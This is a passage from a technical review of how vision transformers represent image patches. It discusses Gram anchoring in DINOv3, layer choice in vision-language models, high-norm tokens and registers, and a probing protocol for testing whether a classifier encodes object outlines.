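The problem is visible in similarity maps. At 200,000 iterations, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a compact region around it. By 600,000, unrelated patches elsewhere in the image had also become similar to the chosen patch. The patch tokens had also grown more similar to the CLS token, which suggests that they were taking on information about the whole image.

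Siméoni and colleagues countered this with Gram anchoring. They scale the patch vectors of one image to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix, $\mathbf{X}_S$ for the current network and $\mathbf{X}_G$ for an earlier checkpoint. An extra loss compares all the dot products between patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^{\top} - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

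Suppose the earlier checkpoint gave a dog patch the vector (1, 0) and a sofa patch (0, 1), so their dot product was 0. If the current vectors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot product is still 0 and so is the loss, because the vectors may change as long as their dot products stay the same. If the current vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the patches have become more alike and their dot product is 0.8. This value appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

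They added this loss only after a million iterations, and segmentation recovered markedly within the next 10,000. Using the checkpoint from 200,000 iterations as the reference raised the ADE20K score from 50.3 to 53.6. Computing the reference from images at twice the resolution raised it to 55.7 and cut the distance error from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. A reference from a million iterations did worse because its patch features had already degraded. The small, base and large versions of DINOv3 learned from this repaired 7-billion-parameter model.

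Gram anchoring preserves similarities between patches whatever their cause, including those that arise because both patches lie along the top of the frame. DINOv3 can therefore produce clean similarity maps and still show the positional effect. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes how well a patch token reveals local appearance from how well it matches the corresponding patch in another view. With a DINO checkpoint as the reference, anchoring greatly improved matching in a base-sized ViT but had mixed effects on appearance. In a large ViT, it made appearance easier to decode in the deep layers without consistently improving matching. A reader who needs one of these properties therefore has to test for it specifically.

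### Choosing and combining layers

Instead of choosing a single layer, researchers can train a probe to weight them all. In *Beyond the final layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that uses attention to combine the layers of a frozen ViT. It consistently outperformed ordinary linear probes across 20 datasets and several pretrained models. The intermediate layers helped most on tasks unlike the model's original training domain. An attentive probe is also more flexible than a linear one, so some of the gain may not come from the extra layers.

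Vision-language models usually read a fixed layer and set of tokens. Many pass the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer of an image network through a small adapter to a language model. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the other layers in two such models, one with a 27-layer SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP2) and one with a 24-layer CLIP, on seven tasks each. In 13 of the 14 cases, at least one other layer did better than the usual one.

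That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual layer would miss first place in 13 or 14 of the 14 cases even if all layers were equally good and only noise separated them. The improvements ranged from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and SigLIP's best layer was the last one on five of the seven tasks. The largest improvement, from 49.9% to 53.2% on 1,438 questions about counting and spatial relations, came from CLIP's layer 20 and is harder to attribute to noise. The test may also understate how useful other layers are, because the adapter was trained on the usual layer and Liu and colleagues didn't retrain it for the others.

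Testing every layer is slow, so they looked for a cheaper guide. They average each image's tokens into one vector, compute the matrix of similarities between images and scale its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ to sum to 1. The entropy is then

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j .$$

The entropy is 0 if the images differ along only one direction, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they differ equally along two. With 100 unlabelled examples per task, the three layers with the highest entropy included the best layer on all seven tasks for the SigLIP model. For the CLIP model, entropy only narrowed the search to a promising range of layers. The averaging discards the positions of the patches, so high entropy is no reason to expect a layer to give good object outlines.

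*CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined all 27 layers of SigLIP2 with roughly the last 14 of DINOv3's 24. Compared with a model that used a single image network, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.8% at counting objects and from 53.8% to 58.6% at pointing to within 3 pixels. This supports the idea that the two networks hold complementary information, but much of the gain may come from adding a second network rather than from the choice of layers.

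### Segmentation inside a vision-language model

The language model's layers also change what a linear probe can decode from an image patch. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) paired one language model with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 in turn. They fitted linear probes to predict each patch's category at the image network's output, after the adapter and at every layer of the language model. Segmentation got worse at the adapter with all three image networks, then recovered over the language model's layers. With CLIP, it ended up better than at the image network's output, while with DINOv2 it recovered less.

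The language model receives the picture only through the adapter, so its layers can't restore details that the adapter removed. Much of the drop must therefore be in how easily a linear probe can read the category from a single token. Later layers can gather evidence from other patches and combine it with general knowledge, such as that a bedroom has a ceiling and no sky. Wu and colleagues found that the recovery didn't restore fine spatial detail missing from the image network.

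They tested the role of attention on pictures in which the probe mistook parts of a ceiling for sky. Blocking all attention to the patches labelled "sky" corrected the mistakes in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the correctly labelled ceiling patches made the correction worse. So attention between patches contributes to the correction, at least in pictures chosen for such confusions.

A patch's position in the sequence also matters. A token in a language model can usually attend only to the tokens before it, so patches near the top of the image have little context, and the recovery was weaker there. The recovery improved when Wu and colleagues let all image patches attend to one another. Without that change, poor segmentation along the top edge may be due to the order of the tokens rather than anything in the scene.

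### Background tokens that no longer describe their patch

Perception Encoder's global tokens are one case of a wider problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on blank background. In a 40-layer DINOv2, the tokens at these spots had norms about ten times as large as the others. They made up 2.4% of all patch tokens, or about six in an image of 256 patches. Their norms separated from the rest around layer 15, and only after about a third of training.

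These tokens appeared on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as part of a plain wall. To find out what they contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| Token | Position correct (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet class (%) | Aircraft type (%) | Car model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 18.4 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| High-norm patch | 22.8 | 25.2 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
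| CLS | – | – | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

A high-norm token on a blank wall predicts the model of a car elsewhere in the picture far better than an ordinary patch token does, but it holds less information about the wall itself. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network recognises patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

A map of class predictions could therefore label a piece of wall "car" even though the network hasn't mistaken the wall for a car. In the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, the object's class ranked first in more than half of the background patches. If high-norm tokens are as rare in that model as in DINOv2, there are too few of them to explain all these cases.

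In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated Darcet and colleagues' study on more models. Darcet and colleagues had found the effect only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but it also appeared in small and base-sized models trained on labels or captions. The original DINO and the base-sized DINOv2 didn't have it. In the large DINOv2, a patch that attracted a lot of attention could have a vector of ordinary length, so it's worth checking attention and length separately.

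The contents of these tokens also vary. In a base-sized model trained on captions, a token's exact position could be predicted slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), though the wrong predictions were further off. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid between stages, the predictions from high-norm tokens were correct 100% of the time, which would happen if these tokens always occupied the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in every model, so their method finds outliers even where no separate high-norm group exists. They regard the underlying cause as unknown.

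### Registers

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding a few learned register tokens to the sequence before training. The network can store this information in the registers, which are discarded at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they generally used four. The high-norm patches disappeared from DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

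Segmentation improved slightly in DINOv2, from 46.6 to 47.9 on ADE20K, and hardly changed in DeiT III and OpenCLIP. The effect was much larger on a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch vectors. Its score on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT III. With OpenCLIP it fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing the spots doesn't guarantee better object regions.

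Registers require training a new network, so they don't help researchers understand an existing one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create high-norm tokens and edits their activations while the network runs, imitating the effect of registers. An earlier method changed only the attention in the last layer. Neither method changes the weights, but an edited network may process the image differently from the original, so researchers should check that its predictions stay the same. For a probe, it's often simpler to exclude the high-norm tokens from the analysis than to edit the network.

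### Checking a classifier for an object's outline

To test whether a supervised ViT-B/16 represents the outline of the main object in a photograph, such as a dog in a living room, a reader needs photographs with object masks. A patch counts as positive if the edge of the mask crosses it. Most other patches show plain wall or the middle of the dog's fur, so a probe that detects any edge would do well if they were the negatives. A fair test needs negatives with equally strong contrast, such as stripes on the rug or folds in a cushion.

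The layers to read are the input to the first block and the outputs of all twelve blocks. Sanghavi's results suggest that boundaries will be easiest to read around layer 5, but another training recipe could change which layer is best. The reader should choose the best layer on one set of photographs and report its score on another, because the highest of thirteen scores is partly due to luck. For a ResNet-50, the natural choices are the outputs of the four stages, all resampled to the same grid so that the stage with the finest grid doesn't have an advantage.

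An outline occupies particular places in the image, so the probe should read patch tokens rather than the CLS token. Plotting the token norms at each layer shows whether there is a distinct group of tokens with very large norms, which should be set aside. These tokens mostly lie on uniform background, so nearly all would be negatives, and a probe could classify them by norm alone and gain a few points without any information about outlines.

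The probe can be a logistic regression with 769 parameters. Its score is easier to interpret alongside four others: the scores from the patch's position alone, from the same network with random weights, and from a simple measure of contrast in the patch and its neighbours, and the probe's score on test images with new textures inside and outside the object. Patches from the same photograph resemble each other, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole photographs.

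Testing whether the classifier uses the outline then requires changing how the tokens represent it. At the chosen layer, one can shift the outline's tokens along the probe's direction until the probe no longer classifies them as boundary patches, then run the remaining blocks and record the score for "dog". For comparison, one can shift the same tokens equally far in other directions along which tokens vary about as much. Random directions are a weaker control, because later layers may ignore directions in which real tokens hardly differ.

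| Result | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No better than random weights at any layer | Training added no outline information that a linear probe can read from one token | Probe pairs of neighbouring patches for whether they share an object |
| Good against all negatives, poor against those with equal contrast | The probe detects edges in general | Refit it with matched negatives |
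| Good against matched negatives, poor on new textures | The outline depends on familiar surfaces, or the new images are too unusual for the probe | Refit it on images with new textures |
| Good on new textures, but the shift affects the class no more than the controls do | The outline is decodable, with no sign that the class depends on this direction | Repeat the shift at earlier layers |
| The shift changes the class score more than the controls do | The class depends on something encoded along this direction | Test whether the direction also carries texture or blur |

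The fourth result could occur even if the classifier uses outlines. If the network uses the outline in block 6 to recognise the dog, a shift after block 8 comes too late to affect recognition, even though the probe may still find the outline there. The fifth result also needs a check that the effect is specific to outlines. If the same shift lowers the score just as much in photographs of lakes and beaches, where no single object has an outline, it has probably disrupted the tokens more generally.
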